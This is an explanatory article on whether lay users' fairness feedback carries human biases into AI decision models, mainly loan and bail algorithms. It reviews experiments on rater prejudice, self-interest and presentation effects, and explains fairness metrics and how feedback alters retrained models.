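# User feedback on AI fairness: whether it carries lay people's biases into models, and whether users should have a say

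## What the dispute is about

User feedback on AI fairness is the practice of asking people without AI training whether an AI system's decisions are fair, and changing the system based on their answers. Researchers have tried it on models that approve or reject loans. Companies do something similar when they train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. Supporters see it as a way to give people some control over systems that judge them. Critics expect it to make those systems worse, because the people giving feedback may be prejudiced and may not understand what they are correcting.

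Suppose a woman applies for a small loan to buy a used car. She owns her home and has a very good credit score. The bank's model turns her down, and she learns that it accepted a man with almost the same details. Her screen has a button labelled "unfair", and she presses it. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021) used a similar pair of applications in workshops with past loan applicants in the United States, Britain and Japan. The researchers wrote them so that the rejection would look plainly unfair to anyone without further information.

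The bank could reverse this one decision and leave the model alone, or pass the file to a loan officer. It could also treat her verdict as a correction, add her case to the training data with the answer changed from "reject" to "accept", and retrain the model. Reviewing one file is an ordinary appeal, but retraining lets her verdict slightly alter the decisions on other applicants. Most of the dispute is about whether a lay person's verdict should have that effect.

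Nakao and colleagues favour involving users but acknowledge three objections. End-users can be prone to bias, which a model that learns from them could copy. They may also lack the technical knowledge to make decisions about fairness. Finally, fairness may be a human right that should apply universally and consistently, in which case collecting opinions about it is an odd way to secure it. For this view, the team cites Reuben Kirkham's work on European human rights law and design. They reply that these objections ignore current practice, in which "a cadre of ML [machine learning] experts and data scientists" monopolises the design of algorithms and end-users have lost any control over how AI affects them. They want end-users to give input alongside others, not to be the sole arbiters.

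The reply refutes none of the objections. A person can accept that lay verdicts carry prejudice and still think that people have a claim to be heard about systems that decide their loans, just as someone can think voters are ill-informed and still support elections. Someone else might find lay feedback harmless and still prefer to leave the work to specialists. Experiments can test whether feedback makes models worse. In a loan study by Nakao and colleagues, users' combined feedback improved one measure of fairness. Who should have authority over such a model is a separate question that retraining can't settle.

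### Who the "users" are

The word "user" covers people in different positions. From here on, "end-user" means a person without AI training who uses an AI system or is subject to its decisions. A decision subject is a person about whom the system decides, such as the woman with the car loan, even if she never uses the software. A loan officer who reads the model's recommendations is an end-user but, in that job, not a decision subject. A hired rater is paid to compare or score a model's outputs for a company or a research team. AI experts build and audit the models, and they usually also choose the data and the measure of success.

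One person can hold two of these roles. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, recruited 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and paid them £9 an hour to look for bias in a program that suggests vacancies to candidates. When a real job site's algorithm chooses which vacancies these job seekers see, they are decision subjects, and a bad choice may keep them from getting a job. In the study they were hired raters with nothing to gain by skewing the result, because the data described 10,000 invented candidates.

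The argument for feedback is about people whom AI affects, but much of the experimental evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to judge somebody else's file. Nakao and colleagues describe their end-users as people on the receiving end of loan decisions, and all 12 of their workshop members had applied for a loan. For a later online study, the team hired 388 people on Prolific, without requiring any knowledge of loans or fairness, to assess applications from a bank's records. Studying such participants can reveal prejudice or confusion, but much less about self-interest, since they have nothing at stake.

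The distinction between end-users and experts is also unclear. More than half of those 388 people had some programming experience or familiarity with AI, machine learning or statistics. In a later loan study, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (*Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, 2023) tried to separate the two groups more clearly by asking people with a background in AI not to take part.

### Putting a number on fairness

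AI experts usually assess a complaint like the loan applicant's using a fairness metric, a formula that scores how equally a model treats groups or similar individuals. Group metrics compare groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender, age or marital status on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Taka and colleagues counted more than 20 fairness metrics, and Verheyden and colleagues put the number above 50, but readers need only a few to follow the debate.

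The simplest fairness measure is the disparate impact ratio, which some papers call the demographic parity ratio. It is the worse-off group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the better-off group's, so a ratio of 1 means parity. If a bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. This is below 0.8, a common threshold in US practice, which the model would just meet if it approved three more women.

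That threshold comes from rules about hiring, not lending. Under guidelines dating from 1978, US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 2024). Computer science papers can make this sound stronger than it is. Nakao and colleagues, for example, write that under US law a ratio below 0.8 means there is discrimination, but the guidelines treat it only as evidence. Smaller gaps can still count against an employer when they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps may not count when they are based on small numbers.

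The official standing of the 0.8 threshold has also weakened. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution, and a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not abolish private claims or claims under state law. For credit, the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a federal rule, effective July 21, 2026, that expressly eliminates disparate impact from the equal-lending regulation. In the experiments, 0.8 is therefore best read as a conventional yardstick, since meeting or missing it does not by itself determine whether a model is lawful.

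Unlike the ratio, the average odds difference takes into account whether applicants would have repaid. It is the average of the gaps between the groups on two rates. In lending, these are the true positive rate, which is the model's approval rate among people who would repay, and the false positive rate, which is its approval rate among people who would default. A value of 0 means parity. Calculating the metric requires a record of who repaid, which a bank has only for people it lent to.

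Other metrics concern the treatment of individuals. Consistency, as Verheyden and colleagues measured it, is the fraction of a person's closest matches in the data who received the same recommendation as that person. The applicant who compares herself with a near-identical man is making a similar argument. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision stay the same if only the person's protected attribute were different. The simplest test is to change "female" to "male" in the file and check whether the decision changes. Stricter versions also change whatever gender would have influenced, such as a career break. A model that doesn't use gender passes the simple test automatically, but it can still approve 60 men and 45 women if it relies on income or length of employment and these differ between the groups.

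### Why the metrics conflict

Some of these metrics cannot reach parity at the same time. Suppose the bank's model approves exactly the people who would repay, who are 60 of the 100 men and 45 of the 100 women. It makes no mistakes about either group, so the average odds difference is 0, but the disparate impact ratio is 0.75 (45/60). To raise that ratio without refusing any man who would repay, the bank would have to approve women who would default.

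| Loans approved | Disparate impact ratio | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60 men, 45 women (all who would repay) | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60 men, 48 women | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 60 men, 60 women | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The last figure, about 0.14, is the average of the gaps between women and men in false positive rates and true positive rates. Of the 55 women who would default, 15 are approved, a false positive rate of 27%, compared with 0% for men. The true positive rates are equal.

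The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Write *p* for the share of a group who would repay. The group's approval rate is then (true positive rate × *p*) + (false positive rate × (1 − *p*)). If men and women have the same true and false positive rates, the gap between their approval rates is (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (*p* for men − *p* for women). This gap is zero only if both groups repay at the same rate or the model approves defaulters as often as repayers, in which case it is useless to a bank. Verheyden and colleagues cite 2017 work by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan for the general point that many fairness metrics are mutually incompatible. As the middle row of the table shows, a model may come close to meeting both criteria with little sacrifice, so the conflict is sharpest for people who insist on exact parity.

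Mathematics shows that one has to choose a metric, but not which one to choose. Someone who thinks a lender may act on any real difference in repayment will favour equal error rates. Someone who thinks women in this town repay less often because employers underpay them will object to a bank passing that disadvantage on, and will care more about equal approval. The two can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the metric. Verheyden and colleagues therefore call the selection of a metric a value judgement, and add that data scientists usually make it and also choose which attribute defines the groups. The choice of attribute can matter just as much. The loan model in the first study by Taka and colleagues started with a ratio of 0.76 for gender, just under the usual threshold, and 0.46 for age.

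### What "biased" can mean

Critics who call users biased may have any of four things in mind, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Prejudice is the most familiar kind of bias. A user's verdict is prejudiced if it depends on the group the applicant belongs to. To test for this, researchers can show the user the same file under a different name or gender and see whether the verdict changes. This is the simple test for counterfactual fairness, applied to the user instead of the model, and it detects favour as well as hostility. Nakao and colleagues mention an earlier study of loan decisions in which people tended to favour members of a protected group. Whether that is prejudice or a reasonable attempt at redress depends on what one thinks the bank owes them.

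The woman who was refused a car loan may be biased in a different way, because she wanted the money. Outcome favourability bias is the tendency to call a system fair because it decided in one's own favour, and disappointed applicants can likewise call it unfair because it decided against them. Her interest in the result is a reason to check her complaint, but it does not make the complaint false, since the man with almost the same details did get his loan.

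Users can also make honest mistakes. She may not know that he asked for a smaller sum, or that he has banked there for twenty years. A user who opens four files, finds four rejected women and concludes that the model is biased against women may have opened an unrepresentative four. One member of the British workshop told the researchers, "I don't really know what a credit score of 921 is," and anyone in that position can misjudge a loan without being prejudiced. Unlike prejudice, such mistakes may be correctable with better information alone, but this isn't certain. In the study by Verheyden and colleagues, participants used a dashboard that explained four metrics, and their median score on a test of their understanding was 40% before using it and 43% after.

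The remaining sense is common in the technical literature and the easiest to misread. Researchers retrain a model on a user's feedback, compute a metric they chose beforehand, and count the feedback as bad if the metric moves away from parity. For example, Nakao and colleagues conclude that not all end-users "give good feedback", by which they mean feedback that raised the disparate impact ratio for foreign applicants. They also concede that this might not be the appropriate metric.

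A user's judgment can differ from a metric because she has a different idea of fairness. When participants in the online study were asked how they had judged the loan system, 26% mentioned affordability, meaning whether the applicant could manage the repayments, and 16% mentioned equality of opportunity. In the first study by Taka and colleagues, more participants wanted to change the weight of car ownership than of any other attribute, including gender. The researchers suggest that these participants may also have been thinking of affordability. Workshop members also cared about procedure. One objected to stereotyping people by postcode, and that objection applies whether dropping postcodes would raise or lower the ratio.

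Suppose a user believes that loans should go to people who can repay them. She sees the decisions in the last row of the table, along with good information about each applicant's finances, and marks as unfair the 15 approvals of women who would default. If the bank reverses those approvals, the disparate impact ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.75, and she looks like a clear case of a lay person carrying bias into a model. But the same change improves the average odds difference from 0.14 to 0, so by that metric she has removed the model's bias.

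A user whose feedback lowers a metric may still be biased. A man who dislikes lending to women could mark the same 15 files, and the ratio would fall by the same amount. A woman who hopes for a loan herself could raise the ratio by calling every rejection of a woman unfair, so a rising ratio does not prove good motives either. To tell these users apart, a researcher has to vary the name on the file, the user's stake in the outcome, or the facts available to the user, and see whether the verdict changes. Anyone who claims that users are biased therefore has to state a standard before the claim can be tested and, if that standard is a metric, defend the choice of metric as well.

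## Evidence that lay judgements of fairness are biased

Researchers who warn that users are prone to bias often cite Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Their experiment concerns people's bias in their own favour. Participants believed that the algorithm was judging them, unlike participants in many fairness studies.

### A personal stake

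In early 2019 the team recruited 590 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and analysed the answers of the 579 who passed an attention check. The workers read that the website was testing an algorithm for awarding its Masters qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. They also saw a table of the algorithm's error rates by gender, age and race. In one version of the table, every group's rate was between 6.2% and 6.5%. In the other, the rates were 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and 0.7% for white workers and 6.4% for Asian workers.

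The workers had to answer quiz questions about the description correctly before they could continue. They then said whether they expected to pass, submitted their worker ID and received a result. The researchers assigned the results at random, so 292 people passed and 287 failed regardless of their record. Everyone then rated six statements, including "the process described is fair", on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings to measure perceived fairness.

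People who failed rated the algorithm 1.03 points lower than people who passed, and people who saw unequal error rates rated it 0.40 points lower than people who saw equal ones. Both figures come from one regression that also controls for whether people had expected to pass.

The paper also compares how much of the variation in ratings each factor explains, using adjusted R² (the share of variation that a model accounts for, with a small penalty for extra variables). A model with the personal result reached 0.161, and a model with the error rates reached 0.055. Both models also include the worker's expectation, so neither figure reflects one factor alone. A model with all the factors reached 0.177. Adding the error rates to the first model therefore raises adjusted R² by only 0.016, while adding the personal result to the second raises it by 0.122.

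The experiment doesn't show that people care more about themselves than about discrimination, because it compared only one unfavourable outcome with one table of error rates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other error rates might have changed which mattered more. The table was also ambiguous, because a woman who reads that the algorithm makes errors about 10.7% of women can't tell whether it wrongly fails or wrongly passes them.

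Some of the effect may be reasonable. A worker with an excellent record who fails has some evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes, and 426 of the 579 participants had expected to pass. But the gap between passing and failing also appeared among the 153 who had expected to fail (p = 0.02). Failing would not have surprised them, so outcome favourability bias is the more natural explanation. This isn't conclusive, because a worker could expect to fail for reasons other than the quality of her work. One participant, a woman over 54 who had seen the unequal table, wrote that she had at least two disadvantages with this system.

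The effect was weaker among more educated people. Among the 70 people with more than a bachelor's degree, ratings barely depended on the result. The gap in ratings between failing and passing was 1.14 points wider among people without a bachelor's degree. Computer literacy did not significantly change the size of the gap, although people with less of it rated the algorithm 0.29 points lower overall. The group of 70 is small, but if the finding holds, general education reduced the effect, rather than familiarity with computers.

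People judge human officials in a similar way. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 209 litigants in which those who got the outcome they wanted thought the court's officials were fairer. Courts still let losing parties appeal, but someone else decides the appeal.

### Who notices an unfair model

Gemalmaz and Yin (2024), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, tested the same tendency in three loan experiments, with 368, 713 and 416 people from Mechanical Turk. Each participant played a small business owner with a randomly assigned credit score and 600 coins. Applying for a loan cost 50 coins, and an approval paid 100. Participants could apply up to ten times, and from the second round they could spend 5 coins trying to raise their score. After each application, they saw flowcharts of the model's decisions on other applicants from both groups.

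Some participants faced a fair model, while others faced one that approved one group 20 percentage points more often than the other at every credit level. The groups were called "red" and "blue" in the first two experiments. In the third they were the participants' own genders, and the unfair model favoured men. The second experiment had two versions to test whether it mattered if low scores were easy or hard to raise.

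Participants rated the model on six statements, for a total of up to 30 points. The table shows the change in that total relative to the total from people who faced the fair model. An asterisk marks a change that could plausibly be zero, because its 95% interval includes zero.

| Experiment | Group the model disfavoured | Group it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | −1.4 | +0.3* |
| Red and blue, low scores easiest to raise | −0.6* | −0.1* |
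| Red and blue, low scores hardest to raise | −2.1 | −0.6* |
| Women and men | −1.4 | +0.2* |

People whom the model disfavoured rated it lower in three of the four tests, while those it favoured did so in none. This largely supports the earlier finding, but the researchers had built the model to be unfair, so the people who complained were right and the people who benefited from it were the biased ones. In this case, a bank that ignored rejected applicants because they had a stake in the outcome would have discarded the better evidence.

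Some complaints are less well founded. The researchers assigned credit scores at random and told participants that the score was the main qualification for a loan. People with higher scores, who could expect more approvals, rated the model as fairer in three of the four tests, by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points for each step up the credit scale. This looks like ordinary outcome favourability. We therefore can't tell from a single low rating whether the model treated the rater's group unjustly or the rater was just unlucky.

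Continued use was an even poorer guide to whether a model was fair. In Gemalmaz and Yin's first experiment, people applied to the unfair model 6.6 times on average and to the fair one 6.2 times, a difference that was not statistically significant. A company that assumed its customers kept using its model because they found it fair would have missed the unfairness.

### The race of the person judged

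Detecting prejudice requires a different experiment, in which the rater has no stake and the researcher changes the group of the person in the file. In 2018 Dressel and Farid asked Mechanical Turk workers to read profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predict whether each would commit a crime within two years. Telling the workers a defendant's race made no significant difference to their predictions. Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, doubted that race could have so little effect and added photographs. Their raters predicted crime rather than judging fairness, but the task resembles a user telling a loan model that it should have accepted someone.

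Their first study had 1,600 raters. Without information about race, raters predicted that 54.7% of defendants would reoffend. Showing only a photograph or only a written label of race changed this little, perhaps because the label is one small word in a block of text. Showing both lowered the figure to 53.1%. The drop came from women's predictions of reoffending for Black defendants, which fell from 63.3% to 59.2%.

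A second study, also with 1,600 raters, was a stricter test because each rater judged twenty profiles in three versions: Black, white and race not stated. Raters predicted reoffending for 54.0% of the Black versions and 55.0% of the white versions. Again, only women's answers differed significantly.

Race affected lay predictions by about one percentage point, in favour of Black defendants. Mallari and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that photographs may humanise the people in the files. Raters who guessed that the study was about race may also have been more careful. Relying on the direction of the effect would be unwise. The paper cites work by Green and Chen in which people helped by a risk assessment tool were more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants.

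A much larger disparity appeared when raters had no information about race. In the first study, they wrongly predicted reoffending for 48.6% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 37.8% of the white defendants who did not. They correctly flagged 71.7% of the Black defendants who did reoffend, compared with 62.6% of the white ones. Averaging the two gaps gives an average odds difference of about 0.10, to the disadvantage of Black defendants. The raters were probably responding to other details in the file, such as previous convictions. In the records, 57% of the Black defendants had reoffended, compared with 37% of the white ones.

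Screening users for prejudice before accepting their feedback might not prevent this problem. These raters came close to passing the simple test for counterfactual fairness, in which only the person's race changes, and any failure favoured Black defendants. A model trained to copy their answers could still make many more false accusations against Black defendants than against white ones.

### How the screen presents the facts

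van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, asked whether the format of the information changes a verdict. They recruited 80 Americans on Prolific and analysed the answers of 75. Participants decided whether an algorithm should use particular facts about people, such as an applicant's age or the size of the loan, to predict who would fail to repay. They made similar decisions about predicting crime. Some participants read a written summary of the data and others saw a scatterplot.

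The format affected which facts participants would let the algorithm use. According to the study's regression for the lending task, the written summary roughly doubled the odds that a participant would allow the size of the loan, compared with the scatterplot, but cut the odds for age by more than half. Participants mostly rejected decoy facts such as an applicant's weight, so they were not answering at random, though several found the graphs hard to read.

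With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But an effect of this kind would be a problem even if every user were unprejudiced and had nothing to gain, because the people who design the feedback screen would be influencing users' judgements. Two banks could reach opposite conclusions about whether their customers object to the use of age because they chose different, seemingly neutral formats.

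Prejudice may also have played a part. One participant who felt very confident in their decisions gave this reason: "Prior experience with individuals in some of the groups outlined."

### Politics, gender and experience

If groups of people disagree about fairness, user feedback depends on which users give it. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) examined such disagreement in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*. They asked 329 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how fair it was for an algorithm to use each of eight facts about a defendant when recommending bail (release before trial).

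Political views made the clearest difference. On a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", each step towards the conservative end was associated with ratings 0.24 points higher, a difference of about one point across the whole scale. The gap was widest for crimes the defendant had committed as a juvenile, at about 1.5 points. Yet people across the political spectrum ranked the eight facts in almost the same order, with the current charge near the top and race at the bottom.

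This political disagreement makes little difference if a developer only wants to know which fact people find most objectionable, but it can determine whether a fact is kept if the developer drops every fact that scores below the midpoint of 4. For example, the regression implies that a respondent in the study's baseline categories would rate minor juvenile offences about 3.4 if very liberal and 5.0 if very conservative.

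Age, education, gender and race had little consistent effect in this study. The researchers found no support for the idea that women might object more than others to the use of gender, younger people to the use of age, or people of colour to the use of race. An earlier study by Albach and Wright, which they cite, checked 4,536 relationships between people's characteristics and their fairness ratings and found 21 that were significant. By contrast, Van Berkel and colleagues found that women gave an average fairness rating of 53 out of 100 and men 65, and that more educated participants gave lower ratings. Their study is weaker evidence on this point because it had 75 participants.

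Ratings in the bail study also varied with personal experience. Respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile offences 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than those who had not. This may be a bias, if a bad experience in court coloured their views, but it could equally reflect knowledge the others lacked. We can't tell which from the survey, because it recorded who had attended a hearing rather than assigning people to attend one.

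A newer pair of experiments shows which disagreements about fairness are deep and which are not. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) gave 1,193 people descriptions of hiring or bail algorithms. One version treated everyone alike regardless of group, another favoured groups that had historically suffered discrimination, and a third favoured the historically privileged. People of all political views and identities approved of equal treatment and condemned the algorithm that favoured the privileged.

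Participants in a study by Lima and colleagues disagreed about an algorithm that favoured the marginalised. In hiring, liberals liked it as much as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it as unfair as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, racial minorities approved of it, while the racial majority did not. The researchers attribute the disagreement partly to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Telling participants that hiring or bail had been systematically unjust did not change their opinions.

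This finding fits poorly with the charge that lay people are simply biased, because a person who rejects preference for any group and a person who wants to correct an old injustice are both applying a principle. But it suggests that a developer can't expect to remove such disagreements with a paragraph of background information.

### Objecting on behalf of others

If fairness judgements mainly reflected self-interest, people with nothing at stake should be indifferent. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* tested this in Britain in August and September 2019. In the experiment, 1,828 people could move money between two other participants who had played the part of bankers, but kept none of it themselves. One banker had chosen a bank that used ordinary financial information, and started with £5. The other had chosen a bank that used advanced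 computing and more personal data, and started with £6.50.

When the description of the second bank was neutral, spectators took an average of 28p from its banker and gave it to the other banker. When the description added that the bank's data might be linked to gender, and that the bank might offer men and women different amounts of credit, they took an average of 62p. The averages were 63p for ethnicity and 76p for social media use. Moving 75p would have left the two bankers with equal amounts. The share of spectators who took more than that, leaving the second banker with less than the other, rose from 17.5% to 33%.

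Spectators' own gender and ethnicity made no significant difference. According to the report's summary, those most at risk of discrimination felt most strongly, though this is not conclusive. Even with that caveat, the summary overstates the evidence. The difference between women and men in the gender version could easily be chance (p = 0.165), and the study could reliably detect an ethnic difference only if it was larger than 100p. The disapproval was also not overwhelming. In a hypothetical version where the second bank avoided tax, spectators who had read the neutral description moved 155p.

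Differences between the situations may explain why these results seem inconsistent with those of Gemalmaz and Yin, whose male participants did not mark down a model that favoured men. The British spectators gained nothing from the bank's methods and read a sentence that plainly stated what might be wrong. The men in the loan game were winning coins and had to notice the unfairness in a flowchart. People probably object to unfairness towards others when someone points it out and they don't benefit from it, and are worse at finding it for themselves when they do.

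Outside experiments, people also give reasons that have little to do with their own advantage. Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, classified 3,697 written answers from a German survey explaining people's views on automated decisions. The answers covered the role of human judgement, shortcomings in the data, effects on society and the properties of the technology. People's stated reasons are not always what moved them, so this is weaker evidence than what the spectators did with money.

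Most research on the subject has a narrower base than that survey. van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023), in *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 200 papers from two leading conferences and found that most relied on participants in the United States and observed them only once. A real applicant might complain angrily on the day of a rejection and think differently a month later, a change that a single survey would miss.

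### Whether experts are less biased

Bias among lay people is a reason to hand fairness decisions to experts only if experts are less biased. None of the experiments described above had enough lay people and AI experts do the same fairness task to allow a direct comparison, but they do contain some indirect evidence.

About 25 of the 329 respondents in the bail study had worked or studied in a field related to law or crime. Their ratings did not differ significantly from everyone else's, but Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that they could have missed a medium-sized difference in so small a group. The comparison also concerned legal knowledge, which is different from knowing how to build a model.

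Lay people's verdicts changed with the format of the data, but experts can also be misled by how data is presented. Van Berkel and colleagues, in their study of scatterplots, describe research by Kaur and others on machine learning practitioners who used tools for inspecting models. The practitioners trusted the tools' charts too much and "took them at face value", when they should have used them to look for problems in the data.

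Training can change opinions. Wang and colleagues report a study by Pierson in which an hour's lecture and discussion on algorithmic fairness made students more favourable to using algorithms in place of judges. This does not show that the students became less biased, since a critic of algorithms could say that the lecture had given them the outlook of people who work in the field.

Lay people's judgements can also be compared with those of systems built by experts. The defendants in the study by Mallari and colleagues came from records that the news organisation ProPublica had used to examine COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting reoffending. ProPublica found that COMPAS was twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants as future criminals as white defendants. For lay raters who had no information about race, the ratio was about 1.3 (48.6% to 37.8%). The comparison is rough, because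 the raters saw only a sample of the records. A judge who predicts reoffending for most people will also tend to have a lower ratio, because they wrongly label more people of every race. Still, the comparison does not support the assumption that the expert system is less biased.

A proper test would give the same loan files to applicants and to the people who build loan models, changing the applicant's gender in some files and the format of the data in others. Self-interest would be hard to account for. An auditor with no connection to the bank will probably look more impartial than a rejected applicant, but developers are rarely that independent. They are often assessing a model that they or their employer made, and they may well want it to pass. To measure that bias, the researchers would have to give some experts a model of their own to defend, much as Wang, Harper and Zhu gave some workers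 a failing result.

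## How a user's verdict changes a decision model

A user's biased verdict affects other people only once someone builds it into the model. The effect then depends on both what the user thought and how the developers use that feedback to change the model's decisions.

### From a click to a retrained model

The model's data on the woman whose car loan it rejected is a row in a table, with columns for her income, housing, credit history and so on. Another column, the label, holds the answer the model should learn to give. In the procedure that Taka and colleagues tested, if she clicks "unfair", the researchers change the model's "reject" to an "accept" label and retrain the model with her row included. If she also moved a slider to make an attribute count for more or less, they apply that change during training.

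When a user flips a label, the new label records her opinion of what the bank should have done. The older labels come from a public set of loan records and show whether a client had difficulty paying. The 1,000 applications that users saw came from a part of the data without this information, so nobody knew which of these applicants would have repaid. The retrained model treats both kinds of label alike, and the researchers measured accuracy against payment histories, so some loss of accuracy was likely from the start.

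A simplified model shows how many applicants one verdict can affect. Suppose the model sorts applicants into groups with similar files and accepts everyone in a group if more than half of the group's labels are "accept". The woman's group contains 100 past applicants, 48 of whom repaid.

| Feedback added to her group | Share of "accept" labels | Decision for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 100 (48.0%) | Reject |
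| One flipped label | 49 of 101 (48.5%) | Reject |
| Five flipped labels | 53 of 105 (50.5%) | Accept |
| One flipped label, counted ten times | 58 of 110 (52.7%) | Accept |

One verdict among a hundred records changes nothing here unless the developers give it more weight than an ordinary record. Once the share of acceptances passes half, the model accepts everyone in the group, including people whose files no user has opened. XGBoost, the model used in the experiments, is more complicated because it adds up the results of many small decision trees, but its developers also have to decide how much a verdict should count. *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback for Improving AI Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the same paper, describes adjusting the training so that feedback and older records contributed equally. With 700 verdicts and 70,000 older records,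 each verdict would then count as much as 100 records.

If a user marks an approval as unfair, the label also flips, to "reject". The woman might open the file of the man who got the loan and press "unfair" because she thinks she deserved the same treatment. But the button doesn't record her reason, so retraining would push the model toward rejecting people like him.

Either click can improve a fairness metric. In the earlier example of 60 approved men and 45 approved women, approving three more women raises the disparate impact ratio to 0.80. Rejecting four of the men does too, but it takes loans away from four people without giving one to anyone else.

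### What changing a weight does

The effect of a weight is easiest to see in a logistic regression, the kind of model Nakao and colleagues used. The model multiplies each attribute's value by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability of acceptance, 1 / (1 + e^−*s*). It accepts anyone whose probability is above 50%.

Suppose two applicants differ only in how long they have been with the bank. On a scale where 0 is average, the newcomer's time with the bank is −1 and the long-standing customer's is +1. The rest of their files adds 0.2 to each applicant's score. If time with the bank has a weight of 0.1, the newcomer's score is 0.1 and the other's is 0.3. Their probabilities are 52% and 57%, and the model accepts both. If a user who values loyalty raises the weight to 0.5, the scores become −0.3 and 0.7, the probabilities become 43%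 and 67%, and the model rejects the newcomer. If foreigners are more often newcomers, their approval rate falls, even though the user didn't change the weight on nationality.

XGBoost instead builds trees that split applicants on one attribute at a time, such as income above or below some level, and it can limit the choice of attributes to a random draw. Taka and colleagues passed users' weights to a setting that, according to XGBoost's documentation, defines the probability of selecting each attribute in that draw. A larger weight for income makes income more likely to be drawn, but it does not specify that a high income should help an applicant, or by how much. In XGBoost's *Demo for using feature weight to change column sampling*, an attribute with a weight of 0 never enters the model.

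Users had little way of knowing this, because the screen presented each slider as the weight of an attribute in the decision. In the first study, the 34 people who adjusted the weight of car ownership proposed an average change of −397%. Cutting a weight by more than 100% would make it negative, and a probability can't be negative.

### Feedback on a model biased against foreigners

In the online study by Nakao and colleagues, 388 participants saw a model's decisions on 300 applications from a bank's records. They could mark each decision fair or unfair and change the model's weights, but only the weight changes affected the decisions, and the researchers flipped no labels. The disparate impact ratio for foreigners compared with citizens was 0.854 in the bank's own decisions and 0.718 in those of the model trained on them, so training had unintentionally widened the gap. The model also reproduced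 the bank's decisions poorly, with a balanced accuracy of 0.618, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Of the 388 participants, 230 suggested new weights, each for an average of 3.7 applications. The team averaged the suggested weights for each application and recalculated the decision. Applications that nobody had edited kept their original weights. The ratio rose from 0.718 to 0.814, just above the conventional threshold of 0.8.

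That figure describes the same applications that participants edited. Different applications ended up with different weights, so the procedure didn't produce one revised model that a bank could use on new applicants. A few decisions may also account for much of the rise. For example, if 50 of the 300 applicants were foreign and the model approved 70% of citizens, four extra approvals of foreigners would be enough.

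The researchers then tested the model with each of the 230 people's average weights separately. The weights of 115 people raised the ratio, to 0.91 on average, and those of the other 115 lowered it, to 0.63 on average. The average over all 230 was 0.77, still better than the original model.

At least a few of the 115 "improvers" must have overshot, producing models that approved foreigners more often than citizens. Nakao and colleagues always divide the foreigners' approval rate by the citizens', so such models score above 1. The improvers' scores averaged 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and with that average, the spread is too wide for every score to lie between 0.718 and 1.

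Even a rise in the average does not prove that users understood the problem, because random changes can also narrow a gap. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, and someone reverses one decision in ten at random. The rates become 58% and 46%, and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.79. A fair test would compare users' weights with random weights of a similar size.

### What separated the two halves

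If prejudice against foreigners explained the bad feedback, one would expect the people who lowered the ratio to have treated nationality differently. The weights they suggested for it did not differ significantly from those of the people who raised the ratio (p = 0.27). The differences lay elsewhere:

| Attribute | Average weight, people who raised the ratio | Average weight, people who lowered it | p |
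|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk level | −0.81 | −1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Type of loan | −0.07 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| Has a joint mortgage | −0.14 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| Years with the bank | −0.21 | 0.19 | 0.073 |

The last row isn't statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, though Nakao and colleagues list it with the others as a major influence. It is also the easiest to interpret. People who recently moved to a country have had less time to build a history with a bank there, so favoring long-standing customers probably reduces approvals for foreigners. The study doesn't show how long the foreigners in these records had been customers.

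The "unfair" marks give little sign of hostility either. Users objected to rejections of foreigners nearly twice as often as to approvals (14.4% of all marks against 7.9%). For citizens, they objected more often to approvals (57.6% of all marks) than to rejections (20.1%). These shares partly reflect how often the model approved each group, so they aren't a clean measure of sympathy. But about two thirds of all complaints concerned approvals, so if the team had flipped labels, most of the feedback would have trained the model to reject people.

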